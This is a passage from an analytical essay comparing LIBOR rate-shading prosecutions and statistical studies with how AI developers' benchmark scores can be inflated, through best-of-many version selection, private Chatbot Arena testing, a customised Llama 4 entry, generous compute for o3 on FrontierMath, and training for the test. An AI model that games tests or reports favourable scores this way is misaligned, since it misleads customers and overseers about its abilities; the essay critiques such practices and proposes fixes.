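The prosecutors had argued that there was one true rate each day. Deutsche Bank's submitters used a spreadsheet, the "pricer", which took in live market prices. According to the prosecutors, it produced the honest figure, which the submitters then altered to please traders. But the main submitter, James King, testified that he also adjusted the spreadsheet by hand on days when no trader had asked for anything. He consulted five brokers every day, and sometimes used the spreadsheet's figure, sometimes a broker's and sometimes one in between. Loans of different sizes also carried different rates, and the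 BBA had deliberately left "reasonable market size" undefined.

The question was at what rate the bank "could" borrow, so the judges concluded that a submission was false only if the bank could not have borrowed at the rate it submitted. The prosecution had to prove that the bank could not have done so, and none of its witnesses said this. Three former colleagues of the defendants did testify that they had known the practice was wrong, but the judges added that the fraud statutes do not punish every dishonourable act.

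Leggatt considered this test almost impossible for a prosecutor to meet. A bank can always find somebody willing to lend at more than the market rate, so no inflated submission could be false under this test. Under English law, Deutsche Bank's 4.295% would be false if the submitter did not believe it, even if a lender might have agreed to that rate.

Nearly every AI evaluation result would pass the American test, because the claim that a model "can score 74%" is true if it has done so once, under any conditions. The English test is stricter because the developer must believe that 74% fairly describes the model, but applying it means proving what the developer believed.

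### Eight convictions out of nine

On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more former Barclays employees: Alex Pabon, Jay Merchant, Jonathan Mathew, Philippe Moryoussef and Colin Bermingham. Their sentences had ranged from two to eight years. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC, 2026), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had referred their cases after finding nothing to distinguish them from those of Hayes and Palombo. ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026) reports that the Serious Fraud Office, which had brought the prosecutions, did not oppose the five appeals and would not seek to retry Hayes or Palombo.

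Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had been sentenced to five years over EURIBOR. Bittar had pleaded guilty but argued that he had done so on the wrong legal basis, as Harris-Davison (2026) reports in *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*. The judges said they would give their reasons later.

The Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people over LIBOR and EURIBOR. Eleven were acquitted and nine were convicted, but the courts had overturned eight of those convictions by 9 October 2026. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions of Hayes and Palombo because of what the judges had told the juries. It did not rule that the rates were honest.

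The trials would have been simpler if the BBA had asked for the rate on each bank's most recent one-month dollar loan above a certain size, because a false answer would have contradicted the bank's own records. It asked instead for an opinion about a hypothetical loan, so English prosecutors had to prove what a submitter believed. They had unusually candid emails and chat messages, but a more careful trader would have left less evidence. The high standard of proof in criminal trials was part of the difficulty, and regulators did not have to meet it when they fined the banks. But the vaguer the question, the more answers a submitter can defend, and the harder it is for anyone to prove that a particular answer was a lie.

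### Sixty-four scores for one model

"How well does this model do on this test?" is also a vague question until somebody fixes the conditions, even though an AI score seems to leave less room for opinion because the model really did give those answers. A developer chooses the model version, the questions, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, how to combine them, and how much computing power to use. If each of these six choices has only two defensible settings, the developer can produce up to 2⁶, or 64, different scores for what it sells as one model.

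Many tests contain some questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, so leaving out questions can look like a reasonable correction. Suppose the developer whose model got 700 out of 1,000 removes 50 questions that it considers faulty, 40 of which the model had failed. The score rises from 70% to 690 out of 950, or 72.6%. Each removal may be justified, but a developer that looks for faults mainly among the questions its model got wrong will mostly remove those questions, which raises the score.

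Majority voting means asking the model the same question several times and submitting the most common answer. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly and its attempts are independent, it will score about 60% with one attempt, 68% with a majority vote of five, and 85% with a vote of 25. A customer could get the same benefit by paying for 25 answers. But a score that counts a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds is useful only to a customer who can tell which attempt was right.

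The computing budget matters for a similar reason. If a model has to stop partway through a hard problem, it usually gets no credit, so a larger budget can raise the score without any change to the model. A customer who pays for a cheaper setting won't get the advertised performance.

A developer can leave much less room for argument by stating its choices. Here is an invented example of a fully specified score:

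> The 1 October 2026 snapshot of Model A, with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, correctly answered 712 of the 1,000 questions in version 2.1 of Test B (71.2%, standard error 1.4 percentage points). The developer gave the model one attempt at each question, without majority voting. The model could run Python code but could not search the web. It could write up to 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per question, including its reasoning. A program compared each final answer with the test's official key and counted refusals and unfinished answers as wrong. The developer had also run the test on four other versions of the model, which scored 68.9%, 69.5%, 70.4% and 70.8%. It removed the test's questions from the training data and did not train the model on imitations of them.

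An outsider with access to the same snapshot could check most of this. If two people run the test under these conditions, their scores should rarely differ by more than about four points, so a second result of 64% would need an explanation. The developer may still have made favourable choices, such as setting a 50,000-token limit that is just enough for this model and too low for its rivals. But readers can see the limit and object to it without having to prove what the developer believed. An outsider can't check the last two sentences of the example, though, without seeing the developer's private test runs and training data.

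### The best of 27

Developers have the most to gain by leaving out the sentence about the other versions. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, each version's score will differ somewhat from its true level by chance, partly because a test contains only a sample of the possible questions. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. Any one version has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.97725²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the best of the 27 scores will be 2.0 standard errors too high.

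With the standard error of 1.4 points in the example above, that is almost three points. The developer would be publishing a real score from a proper run of the model it sells, but the score would still be too high by that amount on average. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. The best of two is 0.56 standard errors too high on average, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of a hundred only 2.5.

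Real versions of a model are not independent, because they share most of their training and tend to get the same questions wrong. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured this correlation across five variants of the openly available model Qwen2.5, using a combined score from two tests. It was 0.46 when they treated the individual questions as a random sample, and 0.92 when they treated one test's subjects, such as law or chemistry, as the random sample instead. By the formula, a developer who reported the best of 27 such variants would still overstate its score by about 1.5 standard errors in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

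Outsiders seldom know how many versions a developer tried. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many undisclosed versions a developer could have tried before chance became a plausible explanation for a published lead. They examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models. In 391 of the pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if its developer had tested nothing else. The third-placed model's lead was convincing only if its developer had tried no more than two versions. The rankings may still have been right, but the tests could rarely separate one model from the next. When leads are this small, a gain of one or two standard errors can move a model up several places.

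### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type in a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Its operators turn the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the operators had let some companies test many unreleased versions of their models privately and publish only the rating of the one they preferred. From January to March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main site before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

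Researchers entered two identical copies of one model to see how much luck affected the ratings. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error for the identical copies were about 20 points either way. If these were the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would be rated about 22 points too high. This assumes that the errors in the ratings are independent, which is fairly safe because different visitors judge each version on different prompts.

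Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the versions could differ in real quality as well as in luck. The gains were larger, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The researchers could not see the ratings of Meta's private versions, so nobody can work out from their data how much Meta gained. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, as they acknowledge.

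Meta's published rating was misleading for a simpler reason. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model rose to second place in April 2025, confusing users because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which was not the version it had released. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this "Experimental" version was customised to appeal to human judges. The operators added the released version to the site and changed their policies.

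Ahmad Al-Dahle, who then led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions, and said users saw uneven quality because the software still needed adjusting. But Meta could have obtained Maverick's rating without training on any test questions, so his denial does not address the main complaint. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a later interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. If he was right, every number Meta published may have been true, even though no single model had achieved all of them.

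In American fraud law, a half-truth is a statement that is accurate as far as it goes but misleading because the speaker leaves out something that qualifies it. The Second Circuit recognised that a half-truth can amount to fraud, though it found the evidence insufficient to show any deception in Deutsche Bank's submissions. A rating that belongs to a different version of the model from the one on offer fits this definition better than the 4.295% figure did. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the company intended to deceive and that the omission mattered, and the word "Experimental" in the model's name would help the defence.

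The Arena's operators defended private testing, replying at first that they published a score only for the model a company released. Willison objected that a company could still enter dozens of versions, release the highest-scoring one and quietly withdraw the rest. In a longer reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators said that every company may test several versions, and that the bias from choosing a winner "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. They said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark the released model's rating as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. According to The Decoder, they also disputed that entering several versions automatically brings an advantage.

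Fresh votes do correct for luck, because a version that was merely lucky won't stay lucky, but the correction is slow if the old votes still count. A rating based on 2,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones keeps half of the original error, or about 11 of the 22 points. Discarding the old votes would remove the error at once. The threshold is also generous, since a company can test ten equally good versions and gain about 1.5 standard errors without any label.

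Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a few private versions at a time, perhaps three. The best score from three equally good versions would still be 0.85 standard errors too high on average, but readers who could see all three scores could allow for that. For tests with fixed questions, a developer could choose its version using half of the questions and report that version's score on the other half. It could then try any number of versions without luck inflating the reported score. If one version really is better, its score on the second half would reflect that, and customers would benefit from the choice.

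### Training for the test

New votes or new questions of the same kind won't reveal that a model has become good at one type of test and little else. Singh and colleagues trained models on data mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track the Arena's, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Such a score is real and repeatable, but a developer could still mislead people about how useful the model is, even if it reported every version it tried.

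It is hard to say where legitimate training ends. Few people would defend training a model on the test questions, because the score then partly measures memory. But practising on similar problems is an ordinary way to teach a skill. Branford and Kraft mention suspicions that developers choose training examples that match SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, too closely. The best evidence of whether such training is legitimate would be the model's performance on different tasks that require the same skill. If the model also gets better at repairing other software, the training has done what customers want, but if it improves only at SWE-Bench, the score is misleading.

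Branford and Kraft also criticise OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. OpenAI paid for the test to be created, kept the partnership secret until it announced its o3 model, and promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This gave OpenAI an opportunity to tune its model to the test, but it is not evidence that OpenAI did so. A written agreement, or a set of problems that OpenAI never saw, would have made the suspicion easier to dispel.

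### Right once and right every time

Reporting one attempt per question is usually the conservative choice, because extra attempts give a model more chances to succeed. But it can also make a model look more reliable than it is, because a single attempt doesn't show whether the model would answer the same question correctly again.

Suppose a model scores 97% with one attempt per question. If it always fails the same 3% of questions, it will also score 97% when it has to answer each question correctly five times in a row. But if it has an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on every attempt, it will score about 86% (0.97⁵) on the five-attempt test.

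Which figure is more useful depends on the customer. Someone who asks a question once and can recognise a bad answer can expect a correct one about 97% of the time. A company that wants a model to process thousands of similar forms with nobody checking them should care more about the 86%. A developer that reports "97% on one try" has said nothing false, but if it calls the model "97% reliable", it is claiming something it has not measured. If it has measured both figures and publishes only the higher one, that is selective reporting, even though the 97% came from one attempt per question on a single version. The fully specified score for Model A would have the same weakness unless it also included a result such as how many of the 1,000 questions the model answered correctly on every one of five attempts.

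## How much shading has been measured

Researchers cannot observe a submitter's best estimate, so they look for shading by comparing the reported figure with some other measure of the same thing. Suppose a bank submits 4.00% for three-month dollars, but payment records suggest that it paid 4.20% on a loan that morning. The gap of 20 basis points can have three parts:

gap = shading + difference in what the two figures measure + chance error

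An unusually large loan or a misleading payment record might explain some of the gap between the reported figure and the outside measure. A researcher who has allowed for such things can attribute the rest to shading, but still has to work out the motive. Finding no gap doesn't rule out shading, because shading smaller than the chance error will go unnoticed and the outside measure may contain the same distortion.

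Emails and chat messages avoid most of these problems. Youle reports that the Financial Services Authority examined about 100 requests from Barclays traders and found that the bank's submissions were consistent with about 70% of them. Some would have matched by chance even if the submitters had ignored every request. Messages also reveal only the people who put requests in writing, whereas a statistical study can cover every bank on the panel, including those whose traders made requests by phone.

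### LIBOR compared with other interest rates

*Libor Manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012) compared one-month dollar LIBOR with other short-term rates between January 2007 and May 2008. It also compared each bank's submissions with its market value and the price of insurance against its default. The paper found some odd individual submissions, but concluded that the evidence was inconsistent with a material manipulation of the rate. Duffie and Stein later listed it among studies that had revealed a substantial and persistent downward bias, a description that is hard to reconcile with the paper's own conclusion.

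The study's result is consistent with Barclays understating its borrowing costs by 20 basis points in one tenor in November 2007, a month the study covers. An honest submission from Barclays would have been among the four highest, which were dropped from the average, and a bank in that position can understate its costs a great deal while barely moving the fixing. The study's data also end three and a half months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the largest gaps opened after the failure.

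One of those gaps is between LIBOR and the Eurodollar bid rate, which is what borrowers offer to pay for dollars deposited outside the United States. Lenders normally ask for slightly more than borrowers bid, so LIBOR should be higher. According to Youle, it was 6 to 12 basis points higher until August 2007. It then fell below the bid rate and stayed 10 to 40 basis points below it until late summer 2011.

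In a 2012 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Dennis Kuo, David Skeie and James Vickery compared LIBOR submissions with two other measures of banks' borrowing costs: banks' bids in the Federal Reserve's emergency loan auctions, and the rates on private loans inferred from payment records. (If one bank pays another $100 million and gets slightly more back three months later, the payment was probably a loan.) Youle reports that LIBOR submissions were 10 to 30 basis points below these measures just after Bear Stearns failed in March 2008 and Lehman failed that September. At other times, the researchers found no statistically significant difference.

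In June 2008 the broker ICAP began publishing the results of a rival survey, the New York Funding Rate. Hou and Skeie (2014) explain in *LIBOR* that it asked banks what a representative bank would pay and published the answers without names, so banks had no reputational motive to answer low. According to Bonaldi (2023) in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, LIBOR averaged no more than 1.5 basis points below this rate in the months before Lehman failed. Afterwards the gap grew substantially and stayed large for at least a year.

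This looks like lowballing, but the surveys differed in other ways. ICAP surveyed banks at 9:30 in New York, hours after the LIBOR banks had answered, and included more kinds of lender. It also asked for the midpoint between bid and offer, but that can't explain the gap, because a midpoint should be lower than LIBOR, an offered rate.

### Could honest banks have produced these gaps?

Skeie helped measure the gap of up to 30 basis points, but he and Hou are cautious about its cause and describe several explanations that involve no dishonesty. Lending between banks had almost stopped, and rates that normally move together can separate when there is little trading. The price of default insurance is a poor guide to what a bank pays for a three-month loan, because the loan rate also depends on how much lenders want to keep their cash. Bankers may also have been overconfident. Each bank estimated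 its own borrowing costs for LIBOR, so if most banks believed they were safer than average, the fixing would be too low even if they all answered sincerely. Overconfidence would matter more in a crisis, when banks' real costs differ more.

The outside measures also have faults. According to *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies* (2020), inferring loans from payment records may involve significant error, and the method fails when banks make no loans, as was often the case for longer periods during the crisis.

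In the euro market, banks can appear to have underreported borrowing rates because of how EURIBOR worded its question. Bonaldi cites research by Cassola, Hortaçsu and Kastl on the European Central Bank's loan auctions in 2007 and 2008. Banks were usually willing to pay more for these loans, which required collateral, than the rate they submitted to EURIBOR for loans without collateral. This looks like underreporting because a loan without collateral is riskier and should cost more, but EURIBOR asked about a typical strong bank. A weak bank could honestly report that a strong one would pay 4% and then bid 4.3% for itself.

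Barclays' admission makes it likely that lowballing caused a good part of the gap in dollar LIBOR, but these comparisons can't show how much. They are also too coarse to detect a change of half a basis point made for a trader.

### Submissions that stopped at the cut-off

To find the traders' shading, Connan Snider and Thomas Youle looked for a pattern that the averaging rule would create. A bank that wants a lower fixing gains nothing by going below the cut-off for the middle eight, so it should often submit exactly the cut-off rate. If the fourth-lowest submission among the other fifteen banks is 4.24%, for example, the bank should often submit 4.24%. An honest bank has no reason to favor that number, since it depends on what the other banks submit that day.

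The full analysis, in Youle's thesis, covers three-month dollar submissions from January 2005 to the start of February 2011. He and Snider counted how often a bank's submission fell within one basis point below the cut-off, and how often it fell at the cut-off or just above it. Because similar banks naturally report similar rates, they estimated what honest submissions would look like by predicting each bank's submission from the whole panel's recent submissions. Their model allowed two American banks to move together, for example, but did not allow a bank to follow whichever competitor happened to be fourth-lowest.

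The real submissions clustered at the cut-off and were scarce just below it. The difference from the predictions was significant at the 1% level for every period and window width tested, except the one-basis-point window in October 2009 to January 2011.

In simulations where manipulation lowered the fixing by 0.83 basis points on average, the test detected a manipulating bank in 97% to 100% of samples. When the average distortion was 0.22 basis points, it detected one in 50% to 60% of samples of 150 or 250 days. The strong results in the real data therefore suggest a distortion of roughly a few tenths of a basis point or more. But the full period has about 1,500 trading days, so the test might have detected an even smaller distortion.

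Lowballing alone should not produce this pattern, because outsiders who judge a bank by its submission have no reason to care which figure is fourth-lowest. But a cautious submitter who wanted the bank to look healthy without standing out might aim for the edge of the middle eight, since that is the lowest figure a bank can submit without being dropped as an outlier. Habit also makes the pattern harder to interpret, because more than 40% of submissions were identical to the previous day's and 65% were rounded to a whole basis point, so ties were common.

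The test also can't show which bank shaded its rate. If two banks both submit 4.24%, one may have reported honestly and the other may have changed its submission to match.

### Submissions that followed the banks' interests

*Financial market misconduct and public enforcement* (Gandhi, Golez and colleagues, 2018) tests whether banks submitted higher rates when they stood to gain from them. It uses submissions from January 2001 to November 2012 for the dollar, sterling, the yen and the Swiss franc, at maturities of one, three and six months.

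Banks do not publish their full LIBOR positions, so the researchers estimated them from share prices. If a bank's shares tended to rise when LIBOR rose, after allowing for the wider market and the bank's credit risk, the bank probably profited from a high LIBOR. The researchers re-estimated this sensitivity over successive 26-week periods, then checked whether it predicted the bank's average submission in the following month. They could do this for only 18 of the 20 banks because the other two had no listed shares.

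When a bank's estimated interest in a high LIBOR rose by one standard deviation, its average submission rose by only about 0.07 basis points. A bank could produce that average increase by raising its submission half a basis point on three of a month's 21 trading days. One bank's submission counted for at most an eighth of the fixing, so the fixing would move by less than 0.01 basis points. Even a move that small could be valuable. Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it could gain or lose as much as €68 million for each basis point, or up to €680,000 for 0.01 basis points.

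The true effect may be larger, because share prices are a noisy measure of a bank's exposure. For the banks whose accounts allowed a check, the correlation between exposure estimated from share prices and exposure estimated from the accounts was only about 0.17 to 0.24. Share prices also reflect the whole bank's exposure over half a year, so the method would miss a trader who wanted a high rate on Tuesday and a low one on Thursday.

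Two results from Gandhi and colleagues fit manipulation better than they fit the innocent explanation, that banks with large interest-rate positions are riskier and so pay more to borrow. If risk were the cause, a large position in either direction should predict a high submission. But when they added the size of the position, ignoring its direction, to their calculation, it had no significant effect, while the direction still mattered. The link between positions and submissions was also almost three times as strong for three-month dollar LIBOR, on which the largest volume of derivatives depended, as for the other rates.

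The researchers estimate that shading raised the panel banks' combined market value by about $33 billion between 2001 and 2010. The five listed banks with the largest fines gained $15.4 billion of this, but only $4.15 billion came from their own shading and the rest came from other banks' shading. These totals rely on the same noisy exposure estimates and are best read as orders of magnitude.

### The shading faded before the rules changed

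This study's most informative result is that the link between banks' submissions and their estimated interests fell to close to zero in 2011 and 2012. Before 2011, the link was about a third stronger than in the data as a whole. In those two years the BBA still ran LIBOR, asked banks the same question, averaged the answers in the same way and published each bank's figure the same day. The reforms to LIBOR itself began in 2013.

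The risk of getting caught rose as regulators stepped up their investigations in 2010 and 2011, and in March 2011 the Wall Street Journal reported that they were examining several banks. Before that, the link had been more than three times as strong at the five most heavily fined banks as at the others, where it was too weak to be statistically significant. Afterwards the researchers found no significant sign of manipulation in either group. Moving the dividing date three months earlier or later made almost no difference.

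Fear of punishment is the simplest explanation, but other things changed as well. The worst of the financial crisis had passed, and banks were changing their submissions less often. In the last 15 months of Youle's main sample, which ended in January 2011, 62% of submissions were the same as the day before. A bank that repeats yesterday's figure, for whatever reason, isn't responding to its traders. The later period also covers only two years, compared with ten for the earlier one, so a small remaining effect could have escaped notice. Gandhi and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all of them in a given month, but they acknowledge that this may not capture every difference between the two periods.

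Youle's comparison of LIBOR with the Eurodollar bid rate offers some support from a different kind of evidence. LIBOR rose sharply relative to that rate in late summer 2011, after news that UBS was cooperating with competition authorities, and was above it again by early 2012. But European banks were in a debt crisis at the time, which could also have raised their submissions.

### Why two studies disagree about the main motive

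Gandhi and colleagues conclude that banks shaded their submissions mainly to profit from their positions and lowballed only in times of distress. Bonaldi concludes that lowballing was the main cause of systematic misreporting from 2007 to 2010, and finds no evidence of manipulation before September 2007.

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods can detect different kinds of shading. Gandhi and colleagues compared banks with one another within each month. If every bank had lowered its submissions by 25 basis points in October 2008, the differences between banks would have stayed the same and the study would have missed the change. A Barclays manager described this kind of shared lowballing in 2007.

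Bonaldi's method is better suited to that kind of shading. He used only three-month dollar submissions to infer what honest submissions would have been, and found that LIBOR was at least 25 basis points too low, on average, in the aftermath of Lehman's failure. His estimate assumes that every bank on the panel faced the same average borrowing cost over time, so that lasting differences between their submissions reflected motives for misreporting. This assumption is doubtful in a crisis, because lenders may have consistently charged weak banks more. When Bonaldi dropped it, he still found that lowballing was the main motive, but he could no longer estimate the honest rate.

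The emails are also a reason for caution about his finding for the years before September 2007. Favours like Deutsche Bank's half a basis point in November 2005 were small and went in both directions, so they hardly affect an average and a test can miss them entirely.

Banks seeking trading profit seem to have moved their submissions by fractions of a basis point on average, over many years. Lowballing probably reached tens of basis points, but mainly in the worst months of the crisis. The formula for the temptation to shade also predicts that lowballing would be larger.

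### Eight developers' scores on one science test

With AI scores, an outsider can often do what no LIBOR researcher could, and repeat the measurement. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, compared its results with developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It chose one model from each of eight developers, the best-performing one that it had tested itself. The scores and gaps are in percentage points:

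| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

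None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation seems to be rare. Mistral had not published its own score, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company had endorsed, which leaves seven self-reported scores.

The comparison is good evidence against gross exaggeration, but it could easily have missed inflation of a few points. A gap counted as significant only if it exceeded about two standard errors, or roughly 4 to 6 points depending on the model. If a developer had inflated its score by three points, and Epoch's standard error was 2.7, the test would have detected this only about one time in five. A developer could gain about three points by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing the best result.

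Looking at all the scores together helps a little. Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, by 2.8 points at most. If honest scores were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, six or more would be higher about 6% of the time. On average, the seven self-reported scores were 1.1 points higher. If Epoch's errors are independent, the margin of error on that average is about two points either way, so the data are consistent with both perfectly honest reporting and an average exaggeration of three points. Self-reported scores could also be slightly higher for an innocent reason, since developers know how to get the best from their own models.

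Epoch's test for a difference between its score and the developer's counts only the uncertainty in its own score, which makes the test too likely to find a difference. But Epoch's standard errors appear to include the chance variation from which questions are in the benchmark, which makes the test too likely to miss one. The usual formula for a score of 73.2% on 198 questions gives a standard error of 3.1 points, almost exactly Epoch's figure for Claude Opus 4.1. Because Epoch and the developer used the same questions, that variation largely cancels out in the difference between their scores. If developers published their models' answers to each question, Epoch could compare the results question by question and detect much smaller gaps.

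Even a perfect match would not rule out training for the test or a lucky choice of version, because either would raise Epoch's score as well as the developer's. The comparison also covers only one test and models released between 2023 and 2025, so it gives no direct evidence about the models developers sell now.

### o3's missing fifteen points

Much larger gaps have appeared on FrontierMath. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rivals scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. On 18 April 2025, Epoch, which created and runs the test, published its own result of about 10% for the released model.

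Chance cannot explain a difference of 15 points. With about 300 problems, the standard error of a 10% score is less than two points. But at least three other things had changed:

- **The computing budget.** Dataconomy's *A o3 da OpenAI reivindicou 25 o teste independente diz tente 10* (2025) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as attributing the result above 25% to "aggressive" settings for computing power during the test.
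- **The model.** OpenAI's Wenda Zhou explained that the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and real-world use, Dataconomy reports. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, had tried the earlier version and confirmed that the released one came with smaller computing budgets.
- **The problems.** Epoch used an updated edition of FrontierMath. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a different subset, and perhaps a more powerful harness.

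OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, but the higher one got the attention. There is no good evidence that the higher score was false, but it was a favourable choice and gave customers a poor idea of the model they could use four months later. OpenAI owns most of the problems, which raises a separate suspicion that the model had trained on them. That doesn't help to explain this gap, because such a model should have done well in Epoch's test too.

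The smaller o3-mini shows a similar gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's claim that the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool. Epoch measured 11% with its own harness. OpenAI also reported a 28% success rate on the hardest problems, close to its rate on the whole test, whereas Epoch found that o3-mini at a lower reasoning effort did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. This difference might arise because a better harness helps most on hard problems, or because OpenAI and Epoch used different problems. Epoch said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

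Critics can be too quick to treat such gaps as cheating. Reiter's *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* describes a test of o1, the model before o3, on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's revised version of the software engineering test. Alejandro Cuadron ran it and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter concludes that OpenAI gamed the test, but concedes that its changes could perhaps be justified. The disagreement shows that the two scores were not comparable, but nobody can work out how much of the gap was shading without knowing what OpenAI would have reported under neutral settings.

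To separate the causes, someone could run the December and released versions of o3 on the same problems, with the same harness and computing budget, and then change one setting at a time. If the released model reached 25% with the larger budget, the difference in computing would explain the gap. If it stayed near 10%, OpenAI had advertised the ability of a different model. Epoch could test only the released version, because OpenAI never put the December version on sale.

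## Basing a financial benchmark on transactions

LIBOR submissions usually described hypothetical loans, so outsiders could not check them the way Epoch checked o3's score. Regulators therefore wanted financial benchmarks to be based on actual transactions. This makes a benchmark harder to skew, though not impossible. It also requires a steady supply of transactions, which most of the markets behind LIBOR lacked.

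### Deals, committed quotes and opinions

The possible inputs to a benchmark can be ranked. Completed deals, such as a loan of $100 million for one month at 4.00%, rank highest. Committed quotes, which are offers to trade that the quoter must honour if somebody accepts, come next. Uncommitted quotes and opinions, including the old LIBOR submissions, rank lowest. An article for Competition Policy International (2013) recommended using completed deals where there are enough of them and committed quotes where there are not, and advised never using uncommitted quotes.

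Suppose a bank holds $15 billion of contracts that pay more if one-month LIBOR rises, as Deutsche Bank did in 2005, and the fair rate is 4.00%. Submitting an opinion of 4.11% costs the bank nothing unless somebody catches it. If the bank instead has to borrow $100 million for a month at 4.11%, it pays about $9,200 more in interest than it would at the fair rate.

Shading a committed quote costs a bank money only if it shades upward. If the bank offers to pay 4.11%, lenders will rush to accept, and it will pay what it would in any real deal at that rate. But if it wants the rate to fall and offers only 3.89%, no lender will accept. An administrator can guard against false low offers by counting only the best quotes in the market, so that the 3.89% has no effect as long as another bank is offering 4.00%.

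Banks can manipulate a benchmark even when it is based on completed deals. Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman (2017), in *A Mechanism for LIBOR*, point out that a bank could push the rate up by refusing the cheapest offers, or down by finding a lender who accepts a low rate in return for a favour on another trade. Two banks could also lend each other the same sum at the same false rate, which would cost them almost nothing because the interest payments cancel out. An administrator can look for matching loans, but a circle of loans through several banks is harder to spot.

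Traders have also manipulated rates based entirely on real trades, such as the main WM/Reuters currency rates, which used trades made within 30 seconds of 4 pm in London. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) describes a more extreme case on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform. A trader used $10 million to inflate the price of a token that served as collateral, borrowed and withdrew more than $116 million against it, and defaulted.

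### How much each deal should count

An administrator who bases a benchmark on trades must decide how to combine them. *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) treats this as estimating a fair price from the trades of people who may profit by distorting the estimate. Their *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (World Economic Forum, 2014) explains an early version for a general audience. In their model, the administrator sees the price and size of every trade but not who made it, and cannot fine anyone. The benchmark must be a weighted average in which a trade's weight depends only on its size. Honest prices differ from the fair price by chance, and a manipulator loses money by trading at a bad price. The administrator chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error, knowing that traders will respond to them.

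Under these assumptions, tiny deals should have almost no weight in the benchmark, because they are cheap to distort. Suppose banks make ten honest one-month loans of $100 million each, all at 4.00%. The bank with the $15 billion position then borrows another $1 million at 4.11%, which costs it $92 in extra interest. If every loan counts equally, the fixing rises by one basis point and the bank gains $125,000. If loans count in proportion to their size, the fixing rises by only about 0.011 basis points.

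That is still worth about $1,370 to the bank, or 15 times the cost. The bank can also borrow $100 million at 4.11%, which again raises the fixing by a full basis point and costs about $9,200. In this simple case, a distorted deal stops being profitable only when the total volume of deals is larger than the manipulator's position, so deterring this bank would require more than $15 billion of one-month loans a day. Duffie and Dworczak likewise argue that manipulation is hard to eliminate because the lending market is small compared with the market in contracts that depend on it.

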